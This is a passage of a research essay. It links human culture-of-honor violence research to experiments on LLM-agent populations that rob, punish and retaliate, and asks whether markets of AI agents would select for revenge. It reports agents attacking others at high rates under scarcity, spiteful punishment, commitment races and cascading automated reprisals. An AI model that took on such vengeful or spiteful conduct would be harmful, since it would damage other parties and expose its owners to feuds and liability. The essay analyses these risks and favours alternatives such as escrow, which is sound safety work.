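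Daly and Wilson's main candidate is inequality, which tends to intensify competition between men. Daly argues in *Killing the Competition* that dangerous tactics become more attractive when the rewards are very unequal. The 2003 talk reported that income inequality predicted homicide across American states, Canadian provinces and 77 Chicago neighborhoods. Men who expect to die young also have less reason to protect their future. In Chicago, male life expectancy predicted homicide even better than inequality did, with a correlation of −0.88 after the researchers removed homicide's own effect on life expectancy.

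Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution, defended the cultural explanation by pointing out that neither white average income nor summer heat explains differences in homicide within the South. Daly and Wilson replied that the failure of one economic explanation does not mean that all others will fail. That is true, but it makes their position hard to refute, because there is always another current condition to measure.

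The best evidence against explanations based on present conditions comes from comparing people in the same surroundings. People born in Texas and New York who live in Los Angeles County have the same courts and much the same inequality, yet their homicide risks differed in line with their birth states. Daly and Wilson themselves attributed the hormone results from the Michigan insult experiments to cultural inertia, since all the students were then at the same university. Two people in one county can still have different jobs, friends and prospects, but it is hard to see why those differences should follow the homicide rates of the 1930s so closely.

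Even so, the migrant study does not refute much of their argument. It shows that people keep something from the state where they were born, but not why that state was still violent when they were children. Successive generations in Kentucky could have been violent because parents passed on an old code, or because each generation grew up with the same poverty, inequality and poor policing. In the second case, attitudes would need to last only one lifetime. In a preliminary check for 1959–61, Larsen and colleagues found that the birth state's homicide rate in 1933–42 predicted migrants' risk better than its rate during their youth. This favors a cause older and more stable than childhood experience, although that cause could be an economic condition as easily as a norm.

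Daly and Wilson also accept that some changes last, and they name third-party justice and professional police as institutions whose effects are not easy to reverse. Two decades later, in *Inequality, grievances, and the variability in homicide rates*, Daly (2023) still ranked inequality as the best established correlate of homicide, but he described impartial dispute resolution as apparently the most influential of the other proposed factors. His reason was that people who can use it do not need to take justice into their own hands. On this view, a court should reduce revenge within about a generation, and slow change would suggest that the court does not yet serve everyone.

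### A decline across three generations

The association between migrants' homicide risk and the old rate in their birth state has also weakened over time. With controls for age and state of residence, it fell from 0.47 in 1959–61 to 0.34 in 1979–91 and 0.21 in 2000–17, halving in roughly 40 years. Expressing it as a percentage of the association among people who stayed understates this decline, because that association also fell, from 0.94 to 0.67. At that pace, the association among people who stayed would take about a century to halve.

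Larsen and colleagues suggest three causes but don't test them. Homicide fell and policing improved across the country after the early 1990s, which may have narrowed the differences between groups. Later migrants may have mixed more with their new neighbors and adopted their habits. The migrants most attached to their home state's way of life may also have moved back, leaving the less attached behind.

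Better policing is probably not the main explanation for the decline, because half of it had already happened by 1979–91, an especially violent period in the United States. Greater mixing with neighbors fits the earlier decline better and is consistent with the weaker persistence in small migrant groups. Return migration could produce the same figures without anyone changing their mind, because it changes who is left to count. To distinguish these causes, researchers would have to follow the same migrants over time and record who returned, who stayed, and whether those who stayed became less ready to fight.

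## What populations of AI agents do without an outside enforcer, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several research groups have let small societies of AI agents rob, cheat or punish one another with no authority above them. Researchers can rerun these experiments as often as they can pay for them, whereas nobody can rerun the history of Kentucky with better courts to see whether its violence would have faded sooner. The agents run on language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. Each agent acts on a prompt, which is the instructions and information it receives before a decision.

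An agent in such an experiment may retaliate because it was prompted to be vengeful, or because it was trained on text in which people often take revenge. Retaliation may also have spread during the experiment because agents that struck back did better than others. Only spread of this kind would show that weak enforcement produces retaliation among AI agents, as it does among people according to the herding hypothesis.

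### Robbers, cheats and donors in 2024

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which nobody has authority over anyone else. Nine agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each started with some land and two days' food, and could farm, trade or rob. The victim of a robbery could resist, or concede and become the robber's permanent subordinate in return for protection. In the standard version, all the agents eventually conceded to a single ruler. Over 85 runs, robbery fell from 39 percent of actions before that point to 4 percent afterwards.

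Robbers waited longer before their next robbery if the last victim had resisted, which suggests that resistance deterred them somewhat. But the agents' prompts described them as self-interested and eager for status, with instructions to concede only if they were sure of losing most fights. Each agent also kept the same traits throughout, so the simulation cannot show which dispositions would spread.

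*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapted a game by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Seven GPT-4 agents took a test worth about 50 points and could cheat for about 30 more. All the agents then learned who had cheated, and any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. Cheating was therefore worthwhile if an agent expected to be punished less than once for every three times it cheated.

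Horiguchi and colleagues set each agent's boldness and vengefulness in its prompt, on a scale from 1 to 7. In two of the ten runs with high settings for both, nearly every agent cheated, and agents punished anyone who punished a cheat because they judged that such punishment disrupted order. The researchers call this a type of metanorm, but it is the reverse of Axelrod's, under which people punish those who fail to punish. In two other runs, an honest agent punished a cheat and a different cheat then struck back. The agents had instructions to be vengeful, though this retaliation resembles a clan defending one of its members.

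Horiguchi and colleagues also let the two traits evolve for 40 generations. In each generation, the two agents with the highest scores each left two copies, the two with the lowest left none, and one trait of one agent changed at random. Average vengefulness fluctuated around the middle of the scale. This is weak evidence of selection, because random changes alone would also pull the average toward the middle, and the researchers had no comparison group in which scores did not affect copying. When they replaced the numerical traits with short personality descriptions, cheats soon vanished in two of five trials but remained common in another.

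*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested twelve agents in a game in which a donor gave up some of its resources and the recipient got twice that amount. The more successful half of the agents survived each generation, and newcomers read the survivors' written strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, donations rose in three of five runs with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, but fell among GPT-4o agents.

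In a second version, donors could also spend some of their resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Agents running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 14 percent of encounters and ended up poorer. Claude agents did so in 0.06 percent, a handful of times in the whole experiment, and ended up somewhat richer. The researchers arranged the pairs so that no two agents met more than once, so a donor could punish a recipient only for how it had treated others, not in revenge for its own treatment.

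Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that success may not explain the changes over generations. Claude may tend to write more generous strategies than the ones it reads, and GPT-4o less generous ones. In that case, donations would rise or fall even if survival did not depend on them.

### Paying to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would spend tokens to punish others without being told to be vengeful, as the GPT-4 agents had been. The agents played in groups of seven over 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. An agent does best by contributing nothing, which is called free-riding, but everyone is better off if all contribute. Agents also chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Members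 of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens and could spend one token to either give another member one or take three away.

Most of the agents rewarded more often than they punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based the game on an experiment in which people punished 1.66 times for every reward. Among the models, the ratio of punishments to rewards ranged from almost zero for GPT-4o to 0.88 for one version of OpenAI's o3-mini. Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed slightly more than the humans did (18.7 tokens against 18.3) while punishing only about once for every 17 rewards.

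The models that worked through a problem at length before answering were often less cooperative. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode in 69 percent of its decisions and o1-preview in 51 percent, though the o1-preview figure comes from a single run. The four conventional models never free-rode.

Agents may have preferred rewards partly because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The game also gave agents little reason to build a reputation for toughness, because their names changed every round. An agent could punish someone for a low contribution in that round, but it could not recognize the offender later, and other agents could not learn to avoid provoking it.

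The prompts in this study gave agents no goal, so their readiness to punish came mainly from training. Success in one round had no effect on which strategies were present in the next, so the study provides no evidence about selection.

### Tournaments between models

Other researchers let models compete over several generations in the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

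Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven such tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). Most had 24 agents: two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, and strategies with higher scores left more copies. The researchers also varied how likely a match was to end after each round.

Grim Trigger is the hand-written strategy closest to a committed type, because it cooperates until its opponent defects once and then never cooperates again. In long matches against older models, it grew from two copies to five. When Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini replaced the older models, it stayed at two, and a strategy designed to identify the kind of opponent it faces grew to seven. The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated right after being exploited, and how many copies of each strategy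 remained at the end.

| Chance that a match ends after each round | Gemini cooperates again | GPT-4o mini cooperates again | Gemini copies | GPT-4o mini copies | Grim Trigger copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4% | 15.5% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 0% | 16.7% | 16 | 0 | 0 |

When most matches ended after a single round, Gemini defected 98 percent of the time and took over most of the population. Grim Trigger died out along with the trusting agents, because retaliation works only when the same opponents meet repeatedly.

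Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the unchanged population in the middle row as a stable balance, but their rounding rule could explain much of the lack of change. A strategy with two copies generally gained a third copy only if its score was at least 12 percent above average, and lost a copy only if its score was more than 13 percent below. Each tournament also ran only once.

In the last tournament, three models played against one another and against a calculating strategy and a random one. After an opponent exploited it, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Claude ended with five, Gemini with six and GPT-4o mini with three, so the most forgiving model did nearly as well as the least forgiving. Selection in these tournaments could change only the number of copies of each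 model, not how forgiving a model was.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in advance, then turned these into computer programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. Agents with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a random member of the population, until only one of the three attitudes remained.

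The cooperative strategies readily retaliated. GPT-4o's cooperated with one another in practically every round, but with aggressive strategies only 37 percent of the time. They earned 3.00 points per round against one another and 1.55 against aggressive strategies. The aggressive strategies earned 2.09 against cooperative ones and 1.81 against one another. In a population with only these two kinds of strategy, the aggressive ones would therefore earn more only if more than about 78 percent of agents were already aggressive. For Claude's strategies, the threshold is about 91 percent.

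From most starting points, then, selection would favor agents that cooperate but retaliate when another agent defects. The agents' attitudes came from the prompts, and their strategies probably came from training text, since Willis and colleagues noticed that the models used well-known ideas from game theory even when the prompt disguised the game as a trade negotiation.

It is unclear whether newer models would behave the same way. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated the method with newer models in populations of 12 and again found a bias toward cooperation. But in a later study it cites, by Willis and colleagues, newer models made outcomes worse. That study used hundreds of agents and a different form of selection.

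The prisoner's dilemma is also a poor model of revenge because an agent earns more in the current round by defecting, whatever the other player does, whereas a herder who goes after a thief takes an immediate loss. Opponents in these tournaments also saw only their own matches, so an agent's harshness toward one opponent could not deter others. The results are evidence about whether selection favors unforgiving agents, but not about whether it favors agents that retaliate at a loss to themselves.

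### Norms and imitation

If every agent in a population started to retaliate, they might share a norm or might only be copying one another. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to tell the two apart by asking agents about their expectations. Twelve agents in groups of four played 20 rounds of a game with a common pot. After each round, every agent privately reported what it thought others typically contributed and what it considered socially acceptable. The researchers used four small models and ran each version ten times.

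Agents came to agree more closely about what others did than about what one ought to do. Asking them the questions also raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, depending on the model. Each agent saw its earlier answers when it made later decisions, so the measurement probably affected what it was measuring.

The only sanctions were poor ratings, which made an agent less likely to get into a good group and could eventually exclude it. Low contributors got worse ratings, but the ratings had little effect on how much they gave next. Discussion within the group had a much larger effect. When the researchers disrupted the populations, expectations recovered faster than contributions.

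Muralidharan and colleagues' method is suited to studying cultures of honor, although they did not study retaliation. A culture of honor depends on what people think of a victim who does nothing. Researchers would have to ask the agents about this or observe whether they treat such a victim worse, because counting reprisals would not reveal it.

### What models inherit from training

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied both the payoffs and the goal. The outcomes then follow largely from the payoffs, as Anagnou and Salge argue in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026). Such experiments show that agents can maintain a norm, but reveal little about what agents would treat as important if nobody had told them. The phrase "public goods game" alone may let a model recognize an experiment described in its training data.

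Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated stake" for something that training leads a model to act as if it cares about. Their main example is conformity. Zhu and colleagues found that models often abandoned a correct answer when the other participants in a simulated conversation all gave the same wrong one, although nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement. Further training to follow instructions reduced this tendency, so the tendency probably came from the original training text. Agents that conform in this way might also copy retaliation from one another, even when it leaves them worse off.

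An agent might also imitate human revenge, answering an insult with hostility because people in its training text did so, even if it has no property to protect and no reputation to lose. Later training to be helpful could suppress this habit. An experimenter could therefore easily attribute a high or low rate of retaliation to the conditions of the experiment when training caused it.

There is some evidence that agents become violent without being told to. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents learned only that they would die if their energy ran out. When energy was extremely scarce, agents running on the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80 percent. Anagnou and Salge consider this weaker evidence than the studies of conformity. The attacks also resemble raids more than retaliation.

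One proposal for identifying a norm is to check whether behavior becomes more uniform, whether it disappears when agents can no longer reward or punish one another, and whether similar populations can settle on different behavior. The second check would be especially useful for retaliation. An honor norm should weaken once agents can no longer treat victims worse for failing to retaliate, unless the agents have come to follow the norm for its own sake. A habit learned in training should continue as before.

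### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to both vary outside enforcement among language-model agents and measure costly retaliation over generations. The table shows how close each of the main studies comes to doing both. One by Gupta, Zhong and colleagues comes close in a different way from the others.

| Study | What an agent could do about an offender | Where its response came from | Did successful strategies spread? |
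|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Resist a robbery | Prompt | No |
| Horiguchi and colleagues | Pay to punish | Prompt, then perhaps selection | Yes |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Pay to punish, but only for offenses against others | Training, then perhaps selection | Yes |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Pay to punish in the same round | Training | No |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Stop cooperating | Training, then selection between models | Yes |
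| Willis and colleagues | Stop cooperating | Prompt and training, then selection between attitudes | Yes |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Give a poor rating | Prompt and training | No |

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents fish from a shared lake, give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and learn from successful peers. Cooperation collapsed sooner when they switched punishment off partway through. They tested this only with simple programs that followed fixed rules, while language-model agents could punish throughout. Switching off punishment between peers also removes retaliation, whereas the hypothesis concerns what happens when the outside enforcer disappears and agents can still retaliate. Nowak and colleagues varied outside enforcement, but their agents could not write or revise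 strategies.

A suitable experiment would give agents property that others can steal. With the figures from the herding example, retaliating would be worthwhile if more than 37.5 percent of would-be thieves saw the victim's record of reprisals, assuming that everyone who saw it was deterred. If there were a court, the threshold would be about 81 percent.

The researchers could show the record to 20, 60 or 90 percent of agents, with and without the court. The theory predicts that retaliation will spread at 60 percent only if there is no court. At 20 percent it should not spread in either case, and at 90 percent it should spread in both. Agents may ignore the records they see, so the researchers would also have to measure how many thieves the records deter.

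Strategies could pass between generations in writing, as they did in Vallinder and Hughes's study, starting from ones that do not mention revenge. Some populations should inherit strategies at random, to separate the effects of selection from a model's habits in rewriting what it reads. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a neutral condition of this kind. The number of copies of each agent should depend on its score rather than its rank. If only the top half survives, an agent can gain by ruining a close rival, so spite could spread even if it deterred nobody.

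Some thefts should be secret, and some agents should know that they are in their last round, because rational bluffers would let those thefts go while committed types would still retaliate. To measure how long retaliation persists, the researchers could introduce the court halfway through in some populations and count the generations until reprisals fell to the level in populations that had always had one. They should count what agents do, not what they threaten, since Anagnou and Salge warn that agents may apologize and promise to change without changing.

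The experiment should test which behavior agents bring from training by comparing a model before and after it is trained to be helpful. For the same purpose, some prompts should ask an agent to look after its owner's goods without mentioning a score. Asking agents privately how others would regard a victim who did nothing in response could reveal an honor norm, but only half the populations should be asked, because asking can change behavior.

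Since populations of the same model can turn out very differently, the experiment would need many of them. If retaliation took hold in 70 percent of populations without a court and 30 percent of those with one, the researchers would need about 24 populations per condition, or 144 for all six conditions, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At the $10.21 that Vallinder and Hughes paid for each run with Claude, 144 runs would cost about $1,500, though the control populations and a more complicated game would add to that.

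## Whether ecosystems of AI agents would select for honor-like retaliation

Until somebody runs that experiment, the best available approach is to check whether AI agents face the conditions that seem to favor retaliation among people. The question matters most for ecosystems in which many agents with different owners deal with one another repeatedly. Several researchers have warned that selection could make AI systems vengeful. Their warnings rest on theory and analogy, as do most of the arguments against them.

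### What agents own and who protects it

Herders are exposed to theft because a thief can drive their animals away overnight, and AI agents are similarly exposed because their money can be taken in seconds. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, describe x402, a payment system launched in May 2025 that lets agents buy data, software services and computing time with digital tokens. The payments can settle on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no bank runs, so a victim generally has nobody to ask for a reversal.

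An agent's owner can limit losses from theft in ways a herder can't. The owner can give the agent only the money it needs for the day, whereas a herder has to leave the whole herd outdoors. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses "rollbacks," tools that would void or undo an agent's actions. Where a rollback works, theft does little harm, so there is little need to deter it. How exposed agents are to theft therefore depends partly on how people design the system.

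Enforcement has gaps. If an agent loses $20 to another agent whose owner lives abroad, suing isn't worth it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says that the rules on agents' contracts and on accountability for the harm they do are still underdeveloped. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that hold their own wallets and have identities independent of any human operator. If nobody is legally responsible for such an agent, its victims have nobody to sue. Human supervisors are also too slow to step in, since AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, as *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out.

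Most agents do have owners, though, and many work through platforms. As Gatta and colleagues note, a platform can suspend an account, keep its history and demand verified payment details. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) goes further, proposing that markets admit an agent only if an unforgeable identifier ties it to its owner's verified legal identity. The same rule would cover any agents that agent helped create. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the American standards agency NIST made agent identity, authorization and security priorities in February 2026. Setting priorities falls well short of providing a working court, but frontier herders seldom had even that much government attention.

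Retaliation may also be punished even where theft usually isn't, because thieves hide, while an agent can deter them only if they hear about its reprisals. In the United States, breaking into a thief's computer is generally a crime even for the thief's victim, so an agent that publicized such reprisals would be publicizing its owner's offenses. Hammond and colleagues make the related point that an agent that builds a reputation for carrying out threats, even when doing so harms its own interests, must also escape later punishment, which they expect to be difficult in many cases.

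### Disposable accounts and shared reputations

A herder is recognizable for life, but an AI agent can often get a new account in minutes. Gatta and colleagues model how this affects honesty. In their model, an agent's reputation has a level and a maturity, which is the length of the record supporting it, and both bring in business. At any point the agent can keep working honestly, or it can steal some of what customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position.

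Suppose an agent is handling $1,000 of its customers' money. Its reputation earns it $100 a month more than a newcomer would make, and a replacement account would take six months to build the same reputation. If a new account costs $1, the agent gains $1,000 by stealing and loses $601. A good reputation gives an agent a reason to behave, but it also creates a temptation to steal, because customers trust a well-regarded agent with more money. Requiring a $500 deposit, which the agent forfeits if it cheats, would raise the loss to $1,101 and make honesty the better choice. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest work more expensive, which can affect how much effort agents put into it.

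Disposable accounts weaken retaliation. A victim can't strike back at a thief that has abandoned its account, and it loses its own record of retaliation if it changes accounts. An agent that can easily open new accounts might also fake such a record by having them "rob" it and then punishing them in public. Gatta and colleagues mention similar tricks with customer ratings, but the extension to agents' reprisals is an inference.

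Retaliation could be more useful to agents that are copies of one another. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models. If one copy retaliates, thieves may reasonably expect the same from the others, so a single reprisal could protect thousands of agents, much as one avenger can protect a whole clan.

Shared protection raises the question of who should do the fighting, as it did in clans. Imagine 1,000 owners whose agents run on one model. A $5 reprisal that prevents a single $20 theft among them is worthwhile for the group, but the owner who pays for it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one spared the theft. Clans dealt with this by shaming men who stayed home. An AI developer could train every copy to retaliate. However, owners give their agents different instructions, and if those change how the agents respond to theft, one copy's past behavior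 will be a poor guide to another's.

### A marketplace with lasting and disposable accounts

Fighting is also less dangerous for software than for a herder. An avenging agent uses computing time and perhaps money, but it has no body to injure and its owner can restore it from a backup. In the earlier formula, retaliation is worthwhile when q > c/(L + c), where L is the loss per theft, c is the avenger's loss per reprisal and q is the share of would-be thieves that a known record of retaliation deters. A low c makes this condition easier to meet.

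In an example with invented figures, an agent sells data analysis for $20 a job and completes 1,000 jobs a month. A hundred of its buyers would like to take the work without paying. The seller can retaliate by bidding against a cheat for computing time that the cheat needs. This costs the seller $5 and delays the cheat's own work, which costs the cheat $60. Retaliation pays if q is above 5/25, or 0.2.

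If accounts last, the seller can recognize every cheat, and anyone who cheats risks $60 to gain $20. Suppose 45 of the 100 have seen the seller's record and believe it. They pay what they owe, and the seller loses $25 on each of the other 55, or $1,375 a month, compared with the $2,000 it would have lost if it had never retaliated.

Suppose cheats use disposable accounts, so the seller can recognize only one in five. A cheat now expects to lose $12, less than the $20 it gains, so even the 45 that believe the record go ahead. The seller loses $2,000 in unpaid work and another $100 on 20 reprisals. Since it retaliates against only a fifth of the cheats, the threshold has fallen to about 0.05, but q has fallen to zero. With these figures, retaliation deters nobody until the seller can recognize more than a third of the cheats.

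Two additions to the market with lasting accounts, legal risk and escrow, make retaliation unprofitable again. If each reprisal carries a 1 percent chance of a $2,000 penalty for the seller's owner, c rises from $5 to $25. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the seller has done the job. Suppose escrow costs 20 cents a sale and reduces the seller's loss to $1 each time a buyer tries to cheat.

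| Situation | q needed | q in the example | Monthly loss if the seller never retaliates | Monthly loss if it always retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting accounts | 0.20 | 0.45 | $2,000 | $1,375 |
| Disposable accounts | 0.05 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,100 |
| Lasting accounts, legal risk | 0.56 | 0.45 | $2,000 | $2,475 |
| Lasting accounts, escrow | 0.83 | 0.45 | $300 | $530 |

The escrow row assumes that cheats keep trying even though they have little to gain, and the seller still does much better with escrow than with revenge. Escrow would have to cost about $1.27 a sale, or 6 percent of the price, to erase that advantage. It also works with disposable accounts, because the seller doesn't need to recognize anyone.

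Retaliation is also less profitable when the seller punishes honest buyers by mistake. Suppose each mistake costs the seller $5 for the reprisal and $40 in future business. With lasting accounts and no escrow, retaliation saves $625 a month, so mistakenly punishing 14 of the seller's 900 honest buyers, fewer than 2 percent, would wipe out the benefit.

### What would do the selecting

Hammond and colleagues compare an agent's training to the growth of a single organism, and the later choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that decide which organisms survive and reproduce. Training and these later choices can favor different agents. For example, a trait that helps an agent in training may put off its customers.

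**Training against other agents** has attracted the most concern. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a vengeful agent as one that values harming, for its own sake, those it thinks have wronged it. They suggest that training could favor this committed type because opponents give in to an agent they believe will fight regardless of the harm to itself. This can happen only if opponents can detect the disposition or meet the agent often enough to learn of it.

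How the developer scores agents may matter more. In the marketplace example, a reprisal lowers the avenger's earnings by $5 and the other agent's by $60. Training that rewards agents for their own earnings penalizes the reprisal unless thefts later fall. Training that rewards whichever agent finishes ahead favors the reprisal even if it deters nobody, because the avenger gains $55 on its rival. For this reason, Macé and colleagues and Hammond and colleagues both warn against selecting agents on relative performance.

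Training may also fail to correct excessive punishments. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone, nobody carries out the punishment, so the damage it would do never shows up in training. Macé and colleagues give this as one way harsh policies could survive. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, had already called such unlimited punishment extremely dangerous and suggested training more forgiving responses. Clifton also asked whether training agents together would lead them to punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off, as people do. Experiments since then have not settled that question.

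Owners who copy profitable configurations would probably be biased against retaliation, because the cost of a reprisal appears in the accounts the same day, while the thefts it prevents do not appear at all. An owner would discover the $625 benefit only by comparing the seller with a similar one that let thefts go. Owners who judge each transaction separately will switch retaliation off even where it is profitable. This is an inference about how people read accounts, and an owner with thousands of agents could easily run the comparison.

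Some owners might choose tough agents on purpose. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that people often do better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and that owners can choose an AI negotiator's preferences quite freely. They warn that this could start a race to the bottom that destroys the gains from bargaining.

In a simple bargaining example, two AI agents have $100 to divide. Two flexible agents split it evenly, a stubborn agent gets $80 from a flexible one, and two stubborn agents fail to agree and get nothing. If owners keep copying whichever kind earns more, 60 percent of agents end up stubborn, and the average agent earns $32 instead of the $50 it would earn if all were flexible. A readiness to punish low offers, even at a loss, could spread in the same way, although stubbornness itself is not revenge.

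**Customers choosing agents** would have mixed motives. Someone hiring an agent to manage money would want one that thieves avoid, but wouldn't want to pay for its feuds. Trading partners also choose which agents to deal with, and they would have reason to avoid a seller that might punish them by mistake.

Whether agents could have a culture of honor, and not just a habit of retaliating, also depends partly on their customers. An agent that let thefts pass could lose standing, since customters might well leave one that keeps getting robbed. But customers would presumably be just as happy if the agent improved its security or bought insurance, whereas a man in the Old South could not answer an insult with such measures.

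**Copying among agents** is the hardest process to predict. Agents can pass on written strategies far faster than parents can teach a code of honor, and they may copy whatever they notice most. Reprisals leave a public record and decisions to ignore a theft usually don't, so retaliation might look more common and more successful than it is. Men can likewise keep fighting when few of them approve of it, because they mistakenly believe that others do.

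A trait can also spread without helping any owner. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than ordinary ones, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. The model doesn't include revenge, but it shows why a retaliatory strategy might become common simply because it is easy to copy, though the same is true of a forgiving one.

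### Why agents might make better avengers than people

A herder's threat is hard to believe because he will be tempted to stay home after the raid. Clifton notes that a threat becomes credible if the person making it has given up the option of backing down. The owner of an AI agent could do this by programming it to retaliate automatically and letting others inspect the code. If every would-be thief checked the code and believed the threat, q would be close to 1 and the agent would rarely have to retaliate.

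An owner can give an AI agent a strong taste for revenge from the start, which would avoid Friedman and Singh's puzzle of how a strong taste could develop from a weak one. This argument depends on outsiders being able to confirm what the owner has installed, and nobody appears to have made it about AI agents.

AI agents may find it difficult to make threats of retaliation believable. Clifton gives the example of two robots that show each other their programs and then press buttons. Unless each can verify that the program it sees controls the other robot's finger, it can't be sure what the other will do. Most agents today run on models that outsiders can't inspect, and an owner can change an agent's instructions a minute after showing them. Agents also lack the visible signs of anger that, in Robert Frank's account, make a hot-tempered man's threats believable.

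Where verification does work, agents or their owners could hurry to commit to threats before their rivals do, which Clifton and others call a commitment race. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. In Clifton's version, a driver gains 1 if only the other swerves, and both lose 10 if neither does, so each has a reason to throw away the steering wheel first. If two agents commit at the same moment, both have to carry out their threats.

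Automatic retaliation can also punish an offense that never happened. Hammond and colleagues recall an American missile defense system that shot down a British plane in 2003. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it. A wrongly punished buyer loses only a few dollars, but agents react so quickly that one mistaken reprisal could set off many more before anyone noticed. Hammond and colleagues compare this kind of feedback to the 2010 flash crash, when trading programs contributed to a loss of about $1 trillion in American share values in 15 minutes. Each counter-reprisal raises c, so c may be higher than the cost of a single attack.

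Training may also make agents inclined to retaliate. Macé and colleagues list imitation of human examples as a separate route to spite, and they name "excessive concern for honor or status" among other traits that could worsen conflict. Present models behave mildly, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* attributes this mainly to training for helpfulness and harmlessness, and argues that it reveals little about future agents that companies train for other purposes.

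### Traders who punished by exclusion

The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, faced much the same problem as AI agents in a marketplace and mostly did without revenge. They sent goods to partners in distant ports, who could easily misreport a price and keep the difference, and a lawsuit overseas was slow and uncertain. According to the economist Avner Greif, the merchants hired only within their own group and refused to hire anyone who had cheated another member. In one case from the 1050s, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with a man in Jerusalem accused of embezzlement until he paid compensation.

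The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this account, arguing that there is little evidence of collective boycotts and that the merchants also used courts. Even so, exclusion is a well-documented alternative to revenge. Otto contrasts Chinese clans, which historically acted collectively to exclude offenders, with the Pashtuns, whose code demands revenge. In Otto's model, exclusion does best where people put less weight on the future, feel moral duties mainly toward their own group and rely heavily on direct give-and-take. An AI agent that exists for only one task has no long future to consider, which would seem to favor exclusion, but its owner may be thinking years ahead.

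Victims usually lose less by excluding a cheat than by fighting it. The seller in the marketplace could refuse to serve known cheats and spend nothing on reprisals. If sellers shared a blacklist, a buyer that cheated one of them out of $20 of work could lose access to them all. Hammond and colleagues favor unique identifiers for agents because markets could then build reputation systems on them, and *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes rapidly blocking agents that breach trust.

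Exclusion also has weaknesses. A cheat among the Maghribi traders could not easily leave his family and community, but an AI agent can escape a blacklist by opening a new account. A market can respond by distrusting all newcomers, but this hurts the honest ones. Rivals might also get an agent blacklisted with false accusations. And exclusion may do little to reform offenders. In the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues, where poor ratings could eventually shut an agent out, fewer than 1 percent of agents were excluded.

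Escrow and deposits avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on memory. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a technical standard proposed in February 2026, under which clients put payment into escrow and an evaluator decides whether to release or refund it. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that a misbehaving agent's deposit could go to the party it harmed. The victim would then recover something, which it never does through revenge. Both arrangements need an honest judge, so they are a form of outside enforcement, but software and a trusted evaluator are much easier to supply than a law officer for every community.

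Agents that can prove how they will behave could also commit to better strategies than revenge. Clifton describes a program that cooperates if the other side's program is identical to itself and otherwise refuses. When both sides submit it, neither can gain by changing programs, even if they will never meet again. Clifton also discusses "surrogate goals" as a way to deal with extortion. An agent credibly adopts an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about and makes that goal slightly easier to threaten than the real one. A threatener then targets the extra goal, and if it carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing that matters. The idea is untested and works only if threateners believe the agent takes the extra goal seriously.

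Legal liability also discourages owners from using agents that retaliate. A herder who killed a raider might gain his neighbors' respect, but a company whose agent sabotages a competitor can expect a lawsuit. A company with a legal department and a reputation to protect will probably prefer an agent that keeps records and files complaints.

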